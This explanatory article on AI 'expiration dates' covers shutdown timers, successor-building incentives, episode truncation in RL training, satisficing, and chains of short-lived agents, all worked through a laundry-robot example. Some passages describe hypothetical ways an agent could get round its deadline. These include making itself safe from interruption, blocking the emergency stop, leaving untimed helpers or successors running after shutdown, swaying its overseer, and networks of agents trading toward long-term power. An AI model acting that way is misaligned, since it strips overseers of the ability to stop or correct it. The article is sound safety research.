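# When an AI reaches its expiration date: successors, restarts, handing back control, and whether the original plan continues

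## What does it mean for an AI to have an expiration date?

An expiration date, for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, is a time fixed in advance at which the system's objective, its running process or its authority ends. One reason to set one is that a machine pursuing a goal with no end always has a reason to keep itself running, and a short task with a firm end weakens that reason. Another is that an automatic stop works even when the people who should switch the system off cannot reach the switch. Things the system set in motion may continue after the date. Some of what happens then merely follows from the state in which the system left things, but some may still be the original plan being carried out.

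Take a household robot whose owner gives it ten minutes to fold the laundry. It starts at 10:00 and its date is 10:10.

The robot is an *agent*, which in AI research means any system described by what it perceives (here, camera images) and what it does (arm movements). *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes the agent function, a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of perceptions, from the agent program, the code that produces those actions on a particular machine. A *plan* is a course of action worked out ahead (shirts first, then towels). A *policy* is a plan in the form of a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot might meet, such as setting a sock aside if it has no partner. The terms are used loosely. *1.1 Planning to Plan* (LaValle, 2020) notes that a plan is also called a policy or control law, and treats "robot", "agent"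 and "controller" as interchangeable.

*Planning* is the computation that produces a plan, which is separate from carrying the plan out. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes acting, planning and learning as three functions that an intelligent agent needs. The robot might do all its planning in the first second and spend the other 599 just moving its arms.

A *utility function*, as Russell and Subramanian use the term, assigns one score to a whole history of states of the world, so that a morning with a folded pile scores higher than a morning without one. The *horizon* is the stretch of future time whose outcomes count in the agent's objective. For the robot, that is the ten minutes up to 10:10. In Russell and Subramanian's account, the utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not contain a copy of it. So "the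 objective ends at 10:10" may describe how the designers score the robot without describing anything inside it. For example, a program they chose for its good ten-minute scores might contain no clock.

### The deadline as a condition on the score

One might expect a deadline to be a fact about the environment, like the time a train leaves. Russell and Subramanian locate it mainly in the utility function instead, and their definition of a fixed deadline has two conditions. Under the first, the agent earns the same for finishing at any time before the deadline. A basket folded by 10:04 is worth as much as the same basket folded by 10:09. (A taxi waiting with its meter running is a different case, which they call a fixed time cost: every minute of delay takes something off the score.) The second condition says that actions after the deadline have no effect on utility:

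$$U([E,A_1^{t}]) \le U([E,A_2^{t}]) \quad \text{if} \quad U([E,A_1^{t_d}]) \le U([E,A_2^{t_d}]) \ \text{ and } \ t \ge t_d$$

Here *E* is the environment, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are two sequences of actions, *t*_d is the deadline and *U* is the score of the resulting history. If one course of action is at least as good as another at the deadline, nothing the agent does later can reverse the order. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a "starter's pistol", where the constraint is on acting too early.

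It matters whether an agent knows its expiration date. Suppose it can choose among three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is at exactly ten seconds, it should run the slowest one, for a quality of 0.7. Russell and Subramanian prove that, in their simple setting, the best program for a known deadline is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, running the three in order gives an expected quality of only 0.25. An agent that knows its date can use all the time before it, including to prepare for what comes after if its objective gives it reason to.

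The second condition is easy to misread because it restricts actions and does not directly restrict outcomes. Nothing a candidate writes after an exam ends earns marks, but the marking happens days later, and the candidate may care a lot about how it goes. Similarly, a utility function can satisfy the definition and still depend on events after the deadline, as long as the agent's own later actions cannot change the ranking. In this formalism, another machine's actions belong to the environment, so a deadline in Russell and Subramanian's sense allows for an agent whose score depends on what some other machine does at 10:11.

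A stricter design shuts that door. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) defines a "runtime limited" agent that takes exactly *n* actions and collects exactly *n* rewards. The definition builds the agent's value up from the end:

$$V^{[0]}(s)=0, \qquad V^{[n+1]}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\left(R(s,s')+\gamma V^{[n]}(s')\right)$$

With no steps left, every state *s* of the world is worth zero. With one more step left, the agent evaluates each action *a* by adding the immediate reward *R* to the value of each possible next state *s′*, discounted by γ, and weighting each sum by the probability *P* of that state. An objective's *terminal value* is the worth it assigns to the state of the world at its deadline. Here it is zero everywhere, so the objective ends when the process does, and a folded pile and a burning house count the same after the last step.

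### Objective, process, authority

A robot's objective and its operation need not end at the same time. Suppose first that only the objective ends. At 10:10, folding laundry stops counting toward the objective, but nobody has written an instruction to switch off, so the robot stays on in the laundry room. Its objective now ranks every action equally, so what it does next depends on how its program breaks ties. It may stand still, or it may do something stranger.

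A short planning horizon is different from an expiration date. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that plans only *N* time steps ahead but keeps acting forever. At 10:00, a laundry robot with a ten-minute horizon would plan up to 10:10. At 10:05 it would plan up to 10:15, and so on, without ever reaching an end date. The short horizon has real advantages even though the agent never stops. Holtman argues that it makes the results of the agent's actions easier for people to foresee, because the agent never starts a project whose reward would come more than *N* steps later. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future also do no immediate harm.

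Now suppose that only the process ends. The robot's objective covers laundry for the whole year, but a timer cuts the program off at 10:10. Holtman also describes an agent of this kind. After it has run for a maximum number of steps, a safety interlock (a mechanism that halts a machine under set conditions) makes it perform a null action at every later step. The agent plans using an imagined world that lacks the interlock, so it plans as though it would run indefinitely and has no direct incentive to prevent the stop. By the same logic, it has no direct incentive to prepare for the stop, so the laundry robot might start a forty-minute load at 10:09. Holtman warns that there can still be indirect incentives to prevent a stop, because an agent that plans to coerce people may find that blocking their access to the emergency stop button makes the threat work better.

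Most of the worry about expiration dates concerns an agent that *does* foresee its stop. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose final goal extends into the future can usually do something to advance that goal while it exists, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. He also points out that software can make exact duplicates of itself, so preserving one particular copy need not matter much, though preserving the goal still does. If the robot cannot move its timer, it will be off from 10:10, but the laundry will still need folding in August, and a second machine with the same goal would fold it. An agent has the most reason to create a successor when, as here, its process ends but its objective does not. A *shutdown timer*, a reward design that makes an optimal agent shut itself down by a fixed time, is meant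 to avoid this mismatch by writing the stop into the objective.

An AI's authority can also expire while its program and objective continue. The owner allows the robot into the laundry room until 10:10 because a flatmate has the room afterwards. At 10:11 the program is still running and unfolded shirts still count against its score, but it no longer has permission to touch them. Whether it obeys depends on its objective or on a physical barrier, such as a locked door.

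*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) gives a much larger example. It proposes a mildly superhuman system that would watch over the planet, hold back dangerous technologies, and cede control of the world within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. The Nanny would have to give up control, but it could keep running. Ceding control is one of the Nanny's own goals, with no outside party to enforce it, and another of its goals is to prevent technologies that threaten its work. Commenting on the forum post *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), jimrandomh pointed out that these goals conflict, because the better AI that should take over is itself a threatening technology, and somebody would have to research and prototype it while the Nanny was in control. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, offered the British income tax as a precedent. By his account, it began in 1842 as a temporary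 measure and expires every year, but is always renewed. This is a weaker kind of ending than a program halting, because someone can renew it.

### Four endings

A *plain stop* is the simplest thing that can happen at 10:10. The robot halts, and no person or other system takes over its work. Even this takes some design, since a robot that freezes with an iron in its hand is unsafe. Holtman suggests that a more advanced agent might follow a prepared shutdown policy instead of doing nothing. For the robot, this could mean putting the iron down and parking its arms.

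The robot may also leave a *successor*, a separate system that it creates or selects to act after it. The successor could be a copy of its program on the owner's laptop, the vacuum cleaner acting on its instructions, or a different robot that it booked online at 10:08. Goertzel's Nanny would hand over to a more intelligent AI, so its ending is closer to leaving a successor than to returning power to people.

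A *restart* runs the same program or model again after a stop, with or without its earlier memory. Restarting without memory is ordinary. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with a mail-sorting machine that reads an address, sends the letter to a bin, and resets its internal state before the next letter arrives. The same program runs thousands of times a day and carries nothing over. A *re-initialisation* is a restart that people decide on, often with new instructions or settings, as when the owner presses start at 10:30 and asks for towels only.

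Finally, in a *hand-back*, decisions return to people. The owner takes the basket and can then fold the rest, leave it, or decide to put the shirts on hangers instead.

An AI can go through more than one kind of ending. For example, the robot may start the vacuum cleaner at 10:08, and its owner, not knowing this, may take back the decisions at 10:10 and restart the robot at 10:30.

### Is the plan still running?

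None of the four endings settles whether the robot's plan is still in progress. Three answers are possible.

An outcome after the expiration date may be an *after-effect*, which means that it follows from the state the agent left and that nothing is still steering towards the agent's goal. For example, a man puts a hot-water bottle in the bed and leaves the house. An hour later the bed is warm because of what he did, as he intended, but if the bottle leaks, nothing will respond. Similarly, the shirts that stay folded on the shelf at 10:30 are an after-effect of the robot's work.

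The agent may instead have left a *stored plan*, meaning instructions or a fixed controller for something else to carry out. A stored plan cannot find a new way to reach the goal. For example, a bank's standing order pays the rent each month while the tenant is in hospital, but if the landlord closes the account, the payment fails and the order cannot find the landlord's new one. The dryer that the robot programmed at 10:09 to run at noon is also a stored plan. Stored plans can still respond to events. A thermostat switches the heating on and off as the weather changes, and a long policy can specify responses to thousands of situations. But all those responses were already set when the agent stopped, so reacting to events is not enough to make something a planner.

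The remaining possibility is *continued planning*, in which a process still running after the date chooses new means to the original goal when circumstances change. For example, a couple go abroad and leave a builder to finish their kitchen. The tile supplier goes bankrupt, so she finds another, and when the new tiles turn out thicker, she has the doors trimmed, all without being told to. Similarly, if the robot left running a program that finds the dryer broken at noon, looks up the weather and hangs the shirts outside, then planning has continued past the robot's date.

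Robotics already uses the distinction between a plan and the process that makes one. LaValle (2020), in *1.4.3 Plans*, lists three things one can do with a finished plan: execute it, refine it into a better plan, or package it as a single action inside a larger plan. Refinement needs a planner, but execution alone does not. In the indoor-robot example in *Refinement*, a planner takes a collision-free route through a building and computes a new route that the robot's wheels can follow. This may produce several versions before the robot executes the last. Packaging can obscure where the planning happens. The noon dryer cycle cannot devise anything, but it may be one step in the plan of a program that can, and someone who looks only at the dryer will find a stored plan and miss the planning around it. To tell whether a system is planning or only executing a stored plan, one has to change the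 circumstances and see whether it finds new means, since either could produce a single smooth run.

Whether the thing acting at 10:11 is the same agent and whether it is following the same plan are separate questions, and they can have opposite answers. If the robot restarts with its memory intact and an order to water the plants, then on most views it is the same agent, but the laundry plan is over. If it instead passes its half-finished folding plan to a newly bought machine from another maker, the plan continues in a plainly different agent.

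"Same agent" is also the vaguer of the two. It could mean the same hardware, the same program, the same memories, or (in Russell and Subramanian's terms) the same agent function, which two different programs might share. Bostrom suggests that for software that can swap memories and switch bodies, it may sometimes be better to identify processes by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies, memories or abilities. By that standard, a successor with the robot's goal belongs to the same thread as the robot. But the robot's *plan* might still not be running, because the successor might work out its own way of reaching the goal without ever seeing the plan the robot had at 10:09.

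## Why would an agent with a deadline build a successor?

An agent with a deadline has a reason to build a successor when, under its objective, the successor is worth more than the time and materials used to build it. The agent uses those before the deadline, but most of the gain usually comes afterwards, so a lot depends on how much credit the objective gives for what happens after the deadline. The standard equation for planning under a deadline has a single term for that credit.

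### Planning backwards from the date

*Dynamic programming* is a family of methods that solve a long decision problem by starting at the last step and working back. Suppose the agent acts at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *T* − 1, and its expiration date is *T*. Let *r*_t(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and let Φ(*s*) be the terminal value of state *s*. The *finite-horizon Bellman equation* is then

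$$V_T(s)=\Phi(s),\qquad V_t(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}$$

Here *V*_t(*s*) is the most the agent can expect to earn from step *t* onwards, and 𝔼 averages over the states *s′* that might come next. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* uses essentially the same recursion for its runtime-limited agent, but with zero as the final value instead of Φ.

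*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from a terminal value of zero. But zero is a choice, and a designer can put any other function in its place. Substituting each line of the equation into the one before it gives the whole problem at once:

$$V_0(s_0)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_T)\right]$$

where π is the agent's policy. The last state, *s*_T, is the entire world as the agent leaves it. The shirts on the shelf are part of it, and so is a second robot in the hallway with instructions to keep folding. Whatever that robot does after the date, it can enter the first agent's choice only through Φ(*s*_T). If Φ gives every state the same value, whether zero or a million, then two plans that earn the same before the date are equally good, however different the worlds they leave. (The second robot could still matter in another way,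 by changing the rewards that arrive *before* the date. Several of the objections below depend on this.)

An agent with an infinite horizon never reaches Φ. In the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a worker with no final period always faces an infinite future, so the same value function applies in every period and the worker doesn't need to track how many remain. Such an agent needs a replacement only if it learns that its process will stop.

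### Ten steps, and a successor that costs two

Suppose a laundry robot has ten steps before its deadline and earns 1 unit for each step of folding. It could instead spend two of those steps building a successor, which would wait until the deadline and then fold for twenty steps, producing 1 unit of folded laundry per step. There is no uncertainty or discounting.

If the terminal value is zero, the robot compares 10 units for working alone with 8 for building, so it doesn't build. If the terminal value counts the successor's work in full, the robot compares 10 with 8 + 20 = 28, so it builds. The two cases differ only in Φ, since the robot has the same abilities and knowledge of the world in both.

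More generally, the robot builds when

$$m+wG>c$$

where *c* is what building costs it before the date, *m* is anything it gains before the date from having built, *G* is what the successor will produce afterwards, and *w* is the weight that later production has in the objective. The weight can also stand for a probability. If the robot is unsure whether work after the date counts, *w* is the chance that it does. With *c* = 2 and *G* = 20, the possibilities look like this:

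| Situation | Works alone | Builds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal value zero | 10 | 8 | Work alone |
| Later work counts in full | 10 | 28 | Build |
| Terminal value zero, but a buyer pays 3 before the date | 10 | 11 | Build |
| 10% chance that later work counts | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 11% chance that later work counts | 10 | 10.2 | Build |
| Terminal value zero, and building is free | 10 | 10 | Either |

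The first row shows what a designer would hope for, but it is easily reversed. The 10% threshold is *c*/*G*, so it falls as the successor becomes more productive. A successor that would fold for 2,000 steps is worth building if the chance that the work counts is above 0.1%.

### The shutdown timer

A terminal value of zero removes the agent's reason to care about what comes after the date, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to switch itself off, so the agent might just as well stay on. In 2022 a researcher who writes under the name davidad described a shutdown timer that does give the agent a reason to switch off.

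Theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 imply that, for most reward functions that don't depend on the date, optimal agents with an infinite horizon tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes how much danger follows from this, arguing that feasible technical solutions would remove the threat and that a fact about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how any one agent will behave. The shutdown timer may be one such solution, since it drops the theorems' assumption that rewards don't depend on the date.

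It does so by joining two reward functions end to end. The first covers the task. It runs for τ steps, and at each step it pays something between a lowest value *L* and a highest value *H*. The second then takes over for at least one step:

$$R_2(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the agent is shut down in } s\\[2pt] -\,C\,\tau\,(H-L) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The quantity τ(*H* − *L*) is the gap between the best and worst conceivable runs of the task, and the designer chooses *C*, a number greater than 1. So the penalty for still running at the limit is *C* times the most the agent could have gained by doing the task better.

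The claim is that an optimal agent shuts down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/*C*, and the proof is short. Suppose the best policy managed it only with some smaller probability *p*. Then the chance of still running, 1 − *p*, would be greater than 1/*C*. Even if this policy earned the maximum *H* at every step of the task, its expected total would be at most

$$\tau H-(1-p)\,C\,\tau(H-L)\;<\;\tau H-\tau(H-L)\;=\;\tau L$$

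Now take another policy that is certain to shut the agent down in time. It never incurs the penalty, so it receives at least τ*L* however badly it does the task. The policy we assumed was best receives less than that, which is a contradiction.

For the ten-step robot, *L* is 0, *H* is 1 and τ is 10. If the designer sets *C* to 100, the penalty is 1,000 units and the robot has at least a 99% chance of shutting down. A trick that earned one extra unit would then be worth trying only if it raised the robot's risk of still being on at the limit by less than 0.1 percentage points.

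The proof assumes that the task rewards have known bounds, that some policy is certain to reach shutdown in time, and that the agent is optimal. Optimality is a demanding assumption for a system that learns by trial and error. Davidad warned that training might instead produce a policy that has its own goals and would ignore the time limit in situations unlike those in training.

As written, the shutdown test applies only to the agent itself. A robot that builds a successor, sends it into the hallway and then switches itself off receives no penalty. The design discourages this separately, by ending the sequence of rewards after *R*₂ so that every state is worth zero from then on. The penalty makes the agent stop, and the zero value afterwards removes its reason to leave something running. A designer could easily forget one of them.

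The robot would reject a plan to tamper with its clock because it would judge the plan by its present objective, under which a robot with a broken clock misses the limit and incurs the penalty. A timer has this advantage over an off switch because the date arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to manipulate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had looked for an agent that would neither stop people from pressing its off switch nor trick them into pressing it, but according to davidad, they gave up.

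The drawback of a deadline is that it gives people no control over the agent before that date. In davidad's example, a robot has ten minutes to do laundry and could spend two of them making itself safe from interruption. Eight minutes of certain work is better than ten minutes at risk if the chance of an early shutdown is above 20%, so the robot would then protect itself. Davidad still thought this much better than the infinite-horizon case, in which even a tiny risk of shutdown threatens an enormous future. A robot with ten minutes has no reason to start taking over the world if doing so needs at least a day.

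### Buyers, wrong clocks and insurance

Readers of davidad's proposal soon suggested reasons why an agent with a timer might still build a successor, one of which was trade. The robot's own objective ends at the date, but another agent whose objective continues might offer to help with the folding now in exchange for a successor that will work for it later. In the example, any help worth more than 2 units to the robot is enough. If the other agent values the twenty later steps at 1 unit each, it gains by offering anything less than 20. Davidad accepted this objection and added that the timer doesn't counteract such incentives, but only avoids creating new ones.

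Imitation causes a similar problem. If the robot earns reward for doing what a person would do, and a person would prepare for next week, then the robot can earn reward before its expiration date by preparing for next week.

A second group of objections concerned the clock. One reader claimed that any uncertainty about the time will lead the agent to carry on acting in case its clock is wrong. The example shows that this is too strong when building a successor means giving up other work. If the robot gives a 5% chance to all twenty later steps counting, the successor is worth 1 unit to it, but building one means giving up 2. A clock that might be a few steps out gives it even less reason to build, because it would need to expect more than two of the successor's steps to fall inside the true deadline. But the objection is right about an agent that has run out of other things to do. If there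 are only eight steps' worth of laundry, the robot finishes with two steps to spare and gives up nothing by using them to build a successor. Even a one-in-a-million chance that later work counts is then enough reason to build one.

One objection is that the timer itself gives the agent another reason to build a successor. An agent that faces a huge penalty for still running will want to be very sure that it is off, so it might leave behind a guard to check and, if necessary, shut it down. Davidad replied that the proof assumes a policy that is certain to achieve shutdown, so the agent needs no guard. He also guessed that a guard would not be worthwhile even with a small failure rate ε, as long as the designer doesn't set the required probability of shutdown, 1 − 1/*C*, above 1 − ε. The objector answered that a reasonable agent never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to achieving shutdown.

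The numbers don't support davidad's guess when a guard takes few steps to build. Suppose the robot's off switch fails once in a thousand times, and building a guard that fixes this takes two steps, a loss of 2 units. With *C* at 100, the expected penalty from a failed switch is 0.1% of 1,000, or 1 unit, so the robot doesn't build the guard. With *C* at 1,000, the switch still meets davidad's condition, because the required probability is 99.9%. But the penalty is now 10,000 units, the expected loss is 10, and the robot builds the guard. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep *C* below 200. Raising *C* strengthens the formal guarantee but also gives the robot more reason to build a guard. The guess works only if building a guard loses the robot roughly as much as the entire task is worth. The objector made a similar complaint, that davidad was assuming successors take a lot of resources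 to build.

Other readers pointed out that an agent which creates successors has no reason to give them a time limit. This matters for the robot with a zero terminal value if it has some other reason to build. Suppose the successor can start folding as soon as it exists, without waiting for the date. If the robot spends the first two steps building, it and its helper each produce 8 units by step ten, for a total of 16 instead of the 10 the robot would produce alone. (The same calculation favours building whenever more than four steps remain.) The robot would therefore build a helper to get more laundry folded before the date, even with no interest in anything later. But if putting a timer in the helper takes a tenth of a step, the robot loses 0.1 units and gains nothing, so it leaves the timer out, and the helper keeps running after the robot shuts off as promised.

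Another objection was that an agent that assigned a tiny probability to time travel might spend the time after its deadline trying to go back and improve its score. Davidad answered that the penalty covers this too, because a better past could be worth at most τ(*H* − *L*), which is 10 units for the robot, and the penalty for staying on to pursue it is *C* times as large.

### Satisficing and breaking ties

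Much of this problem depends on the agent pursuing even the last small gains in expected reward, so one proposed remedy is a *satisficer*. It accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set target, whereas a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected score. Davidad and one of the critics both thought satisficing might combine well with the timer. The critic suggested that a satisficer might avoid turning itself into an open-ended optimiser if such an optimiser would be harder to shut down by the date.

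For the ten-step robot, the effect of satisficing depends on the target. If later work counts in full, working alone scores 10 and building a successor scores 28. A maximiser would therefore build, but a satisficer with a target of 9 could do either. With a target of 15, it would have to build. If the terminal value is zero and the target is 8, a satisficer may build a successor that a maximiser would reject, because building still scores 8.

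The forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that an agent that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximiser is the easiest way to hit its target, because having a maximiser around gives an expected score at least as high as having a satisficer around. In a commenter's example, Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show in which she gets 8 paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected score before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected score to 9, so she rewrites herself. Another commenter thought the more realistic danger was that a satisficer would build a maximising helper to gather resources for it, and that the helper would continue unsupervised after the satisficer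 was content.

Other commenters objected to the definition. If "enough" is part of the utility function, so that nothing above 9 paperclips adds to the score, then the agent has no reason to prefer either being or not being a maximiser. Both versions of the definition leave the agent with many equally good options, and someone has to specify how it chooses.

The same thing happens to an ordinary maximiser when building is free and the terminal value is zero. Working alone and building both give 10, so the objective favours neither. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which studies when an AI would gain from confronting people, calls indifference a knife-edge case that even an infinitesimal change would resolve in practice, so it would be unwise to rely on indifference as a safeguard. Davidad suggested a tie-breaker: among the options with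 the highest score, the agent should choose the one that uses the least energy. This would stop the robot from building a free successor out of indifference. But the rule applies only to exact ties, so even a slight advantage to building, such as a buyer's offer of a thousandth of a unit, would override it. Subtracting the energy from the score would be sturdier. If the successor's energy counted as half a unit, the robot would need at least a 2.5% chance that all the later work counts before it built.

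### Whether training treats the date as an end

So far, a designer has written down the terminal value. Many agents instead get their values through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Training is usually divided into *episodes* that each stop after a fixed number of steps. Whether the agent learns to act as if no reward could follow that stop depends on a detail of the training code.

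*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library of practice environments for reinforcement learning and distinguishes two ways for an episode to stop. An episode *terminates* when the agent reaches a state of success or failure after which it can earn no more rewards. Experimenters *truncate* an episode when they stop it because time is up, even though it could have continued. The library's time-limit tool truncates episodes, and the library applies it to environments by default.

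The difference shows up in how the algorithm values the last step. Many algorithms *bootstrap*, meaning that they fill in rewards they haven't observed with their own current estimate of what those rewards would be. If the agent receives reward *r* on the last step and finishes in state *s*_T, the algorithm adjusts its estimate for the previous state towards the target

$$y=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the episode terminates}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s_T) & \text{if the episode is truncated}\end{cases}$$

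where γ is a discount factor and *v̂* is the current estimate. The extra term in the second line is a terminal value. Nobody wrote it into the objective, but truncation puts it there.

Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent should drive those laps as fast as possible, even if the car will crash just after the line. If the finish is a truncation, training encourages the agent to drive as though the race would continue, so it finishes slightly slower but can safely keep going.

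Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found both kinds of behaviour in experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. One agent knew it had 300 steps, and its training treated the limit as a real end. It learned to hop along efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, in a dive that would have made it fall a moment later. Another agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, but with bootstrapping at the cut-off, learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Short training episodes are therefore not evidence that an agent has a short horizon.

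In a smaller experiment, an agent on a grid has three steps to reach a corner worth 50 points or another worth 20, and it loses 1 point for each move. When the agent was given the remaining time and training counted no reward after step three, it learned to go to the nearest corner if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay put. When training bootstrapped at the cut-off, adding an estimate of later reward, the agent learned to head for the 50 from anywhere. The standard agent, which also treated the limit as the end but wasn't given the remaining time, always set off for the nearest corner, even when it couldn't arrive in time. Pardo and colleagues explain that for such an agent the same square sometimes leads to more reward and sometimes to a sudden stop, so it learns an average of the two. Training an agent to act on an expiration date therefore requires counting no reward after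 the date and giving the agent the remaining time.

A true end also makes the agent careless about the state it leaves behind. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, and every later step in the trap loses 1. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. If the next twenty steps also counted, that jump would score −19 and the agent would never make it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports a related effect in agents that have to survive on a limited budget. They seek risk when the horizon is short and become neutral or cautious as it grows. In one case, the agent stopped taking its risky action once the horizon reached a length somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

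Truncation makes an agent value the future, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to build a replacement. If the laundry robot learned under truncation and expects to be there for the next twenty steps, working alone is worth 10 + 20 = 30 to it. If there is only enough laundry for one robot at a time, building a successor is worth 8 + 20 = 28, so it doesn't build one. The danger comes when the robot discovers that it will stop at step ten. It still values the later steps but can't do that work itself, so the choice is again between 10 for working alone and 28 for building. A developer creates this mismatch by training an agent with truncation and then deploying it with a hard expiration date.

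A pause can do the same. One reader suggested to davidad that the agent pause at its expiration date while people decide whether to run it again. Davidad agreed, provided that training doesn't give the agent considering whether to pause any credit for the later run.

Some designs try to prevent an agent from earning any reward after its episode ends. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent called BoMAI, which works in a closed room while an operator gives it rewards. It can't get power over the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode is over and its rewards are final, so outside power is useless to it. But BoMAI has to learn how the world works, including that outside power is useless. It might instead hypothesize that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, which somebody could still change after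 the door opens.

*MONA* (2025) shortens the agent's horizon to a single action. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how good the overseer expects the consequences to be. A theorem in the paper shows that, when choosing an action, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent won't build a successor for the sake of the successor's later output, but it will build one if the overseer approves strongly enough. An approval worth 3 units has the same effect on the ten-step robot as the buyer's payment. The overseer now has to predict the long-term consequences, and the agent also has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action.

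A short horizon can also be hard to verify from the outside. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a video recommender that picks each video separately but scores it by its predicted effect on how long the user will keep watching. Each decision looks short-sighted, yet the prediction depends on what both the user and the system will do later. The paper suggests that the effective horizon of a repeatedly retrained recommender may be the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises. By that standard, a laundry robot that chooses one step at a time by "predicted tidiness of the flat next month" has a horizon of a month.

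### A chain of short-lived agents

Suppose no single agent lasts long, but each leaves a successor and counts the successor's score as part of its own. Let *v*_t be what agent *t* earns in its own lifetime, and let β be the weight it gives to the next agent's score. Then

$$U_t=v_t+\beta U_{t+1}=v_t+\beta v_{t+1}+\beta^2v_{t+2}+\dots$$

Each agent looks only one link ahead, but its successor's score includes the score of the agent after that, so the first agent's objective includes the whole future of the chain. A single long-lived planner that discounted each period by β would also maximise the sum on the right. Each agent's terminal value is β times its successor's value function, which is the same Bellman recursion the planner would use, so the agents and the planner make the same choices if they have the same options.

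Each agent has to value the *whole* score of the next one. Suppose three laundry robots run one after another for ten steps each, and each can use two of its steps to build the next. A planner counting all thirty steps would have the first two robots build, for a score of 8 + 8 + 10 = 26. With β equal to 1, a first robot that adds the second robot's full score to its own makes the same choice and also gets 26. But suppose each robot counts only its own *folding* and its immediate successor's. The second robot will still want to build the third. The first would prefer that it didn't, because the first would then score 8 + 10 = 18 instead of 8 + 8 = 16. The first robot therefore has a reason to build a second robot that can't build anything, which would end the chain with the second robot.

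Economists have worked this out for families. *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (Barro, 1974) asked whether people feel richer when a government cuts taxes and borrows the money, leaving later generations to repay the debt. Barro showed that the shortness of human life gives people no reason to feel richer as long as a chain of "operative intergenerational transfers" connects the generations. Parents who already leave money to their children would respond to the tax cut by leaving more, to cover the children's higher taxes, so the family behaves as if it were one person who lives forever.

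*Bequests and the modified golden rule* (Groth, 2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the conditions under which this works. The parents must care about their children's wellbeing for its own sake. If they only enjoy giving, their utility depends on the size of the gift and not on the utility of their children or later descendants. The discounted sum must also converge. Finally, the model assumes everyone has perfect foresight, including about how their descendants will respond to what they inherit.

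Above all, the parents must want to leave something. Groth writes *R* for the rate at which parents discount the next generation's utility. In the long run, parents leave bequests if and only if *R* is lower than the interest rate the economy would have settled at with no bequest motive. If *R* is higher, parents would like to take money from their children, but the law doesn't let them pass on debts. They leave nothing and the chain breaks, even though they still care about their children to some extent. The same can happen to the robots. Let β be the weight a robot gives its successor's score. If the line could go on indefinitely, a robot that builds would score *U* = 8 + β*U*, or 8/(1 − β). This is better than 10 only if β is above 0.2, so a robot with a β of 0.15 builds nothing, even though it cares about its successor.

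Groth doubts that real families fit the model. Only some people leave bequests, and some bequests are accidental, because people don't know when they will die and can't fully insure against living a long time. Family members fight, and marriages connect dynasties until the boundaries between them are unclear. Some of these doubts also apply to machines. An agent that doesn't know its expiration date may leave resources it meant to use, so an unspent budget isn't evidence of a plan for a successor. The doubts about conflict and marriage may apply less well, because a program can copy itself without a partner and the copy might have exactly the same objective, though proving that a successor can be trusted is a separate problem.

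Chains can also form among agents with a terminal value of zero. The robot that built a helper early on did so because the helper would fold more before step ten than the robot gave up by building it. If the helper has ten steps of its own and the same kind of objective, it has the same reason to build a third robot, and so on. Even if the helper spends two steps building, the first robot gets at least 8 + 6 = 14 units, which is still more than it would get working alone. The folding could continue for as long as there is laundry, although no robot in the chain cares about anything after its own deadline.

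Such a chain needn't plan like a single agent. Suppose that at step one a robot could spend 3 units on a repair that would save 1 unit at every step from step thirty onwards. A long-lived planner that didn't discount the future would make the repair, and so would a chain in which each robot fully values the next one's score. Self-interested robots wouldn't make it unless they could sell it. If their lifetimes overlap, the first robot might make the repair because the second will pay for it, and the second might pay because it expects to sell to the third. One of davidad's readers raised this possibility, suggesting that a population of time-limited agents could trade with one another so that the network as a whole seeks power over the long term, even though each agent still shuts down on time.

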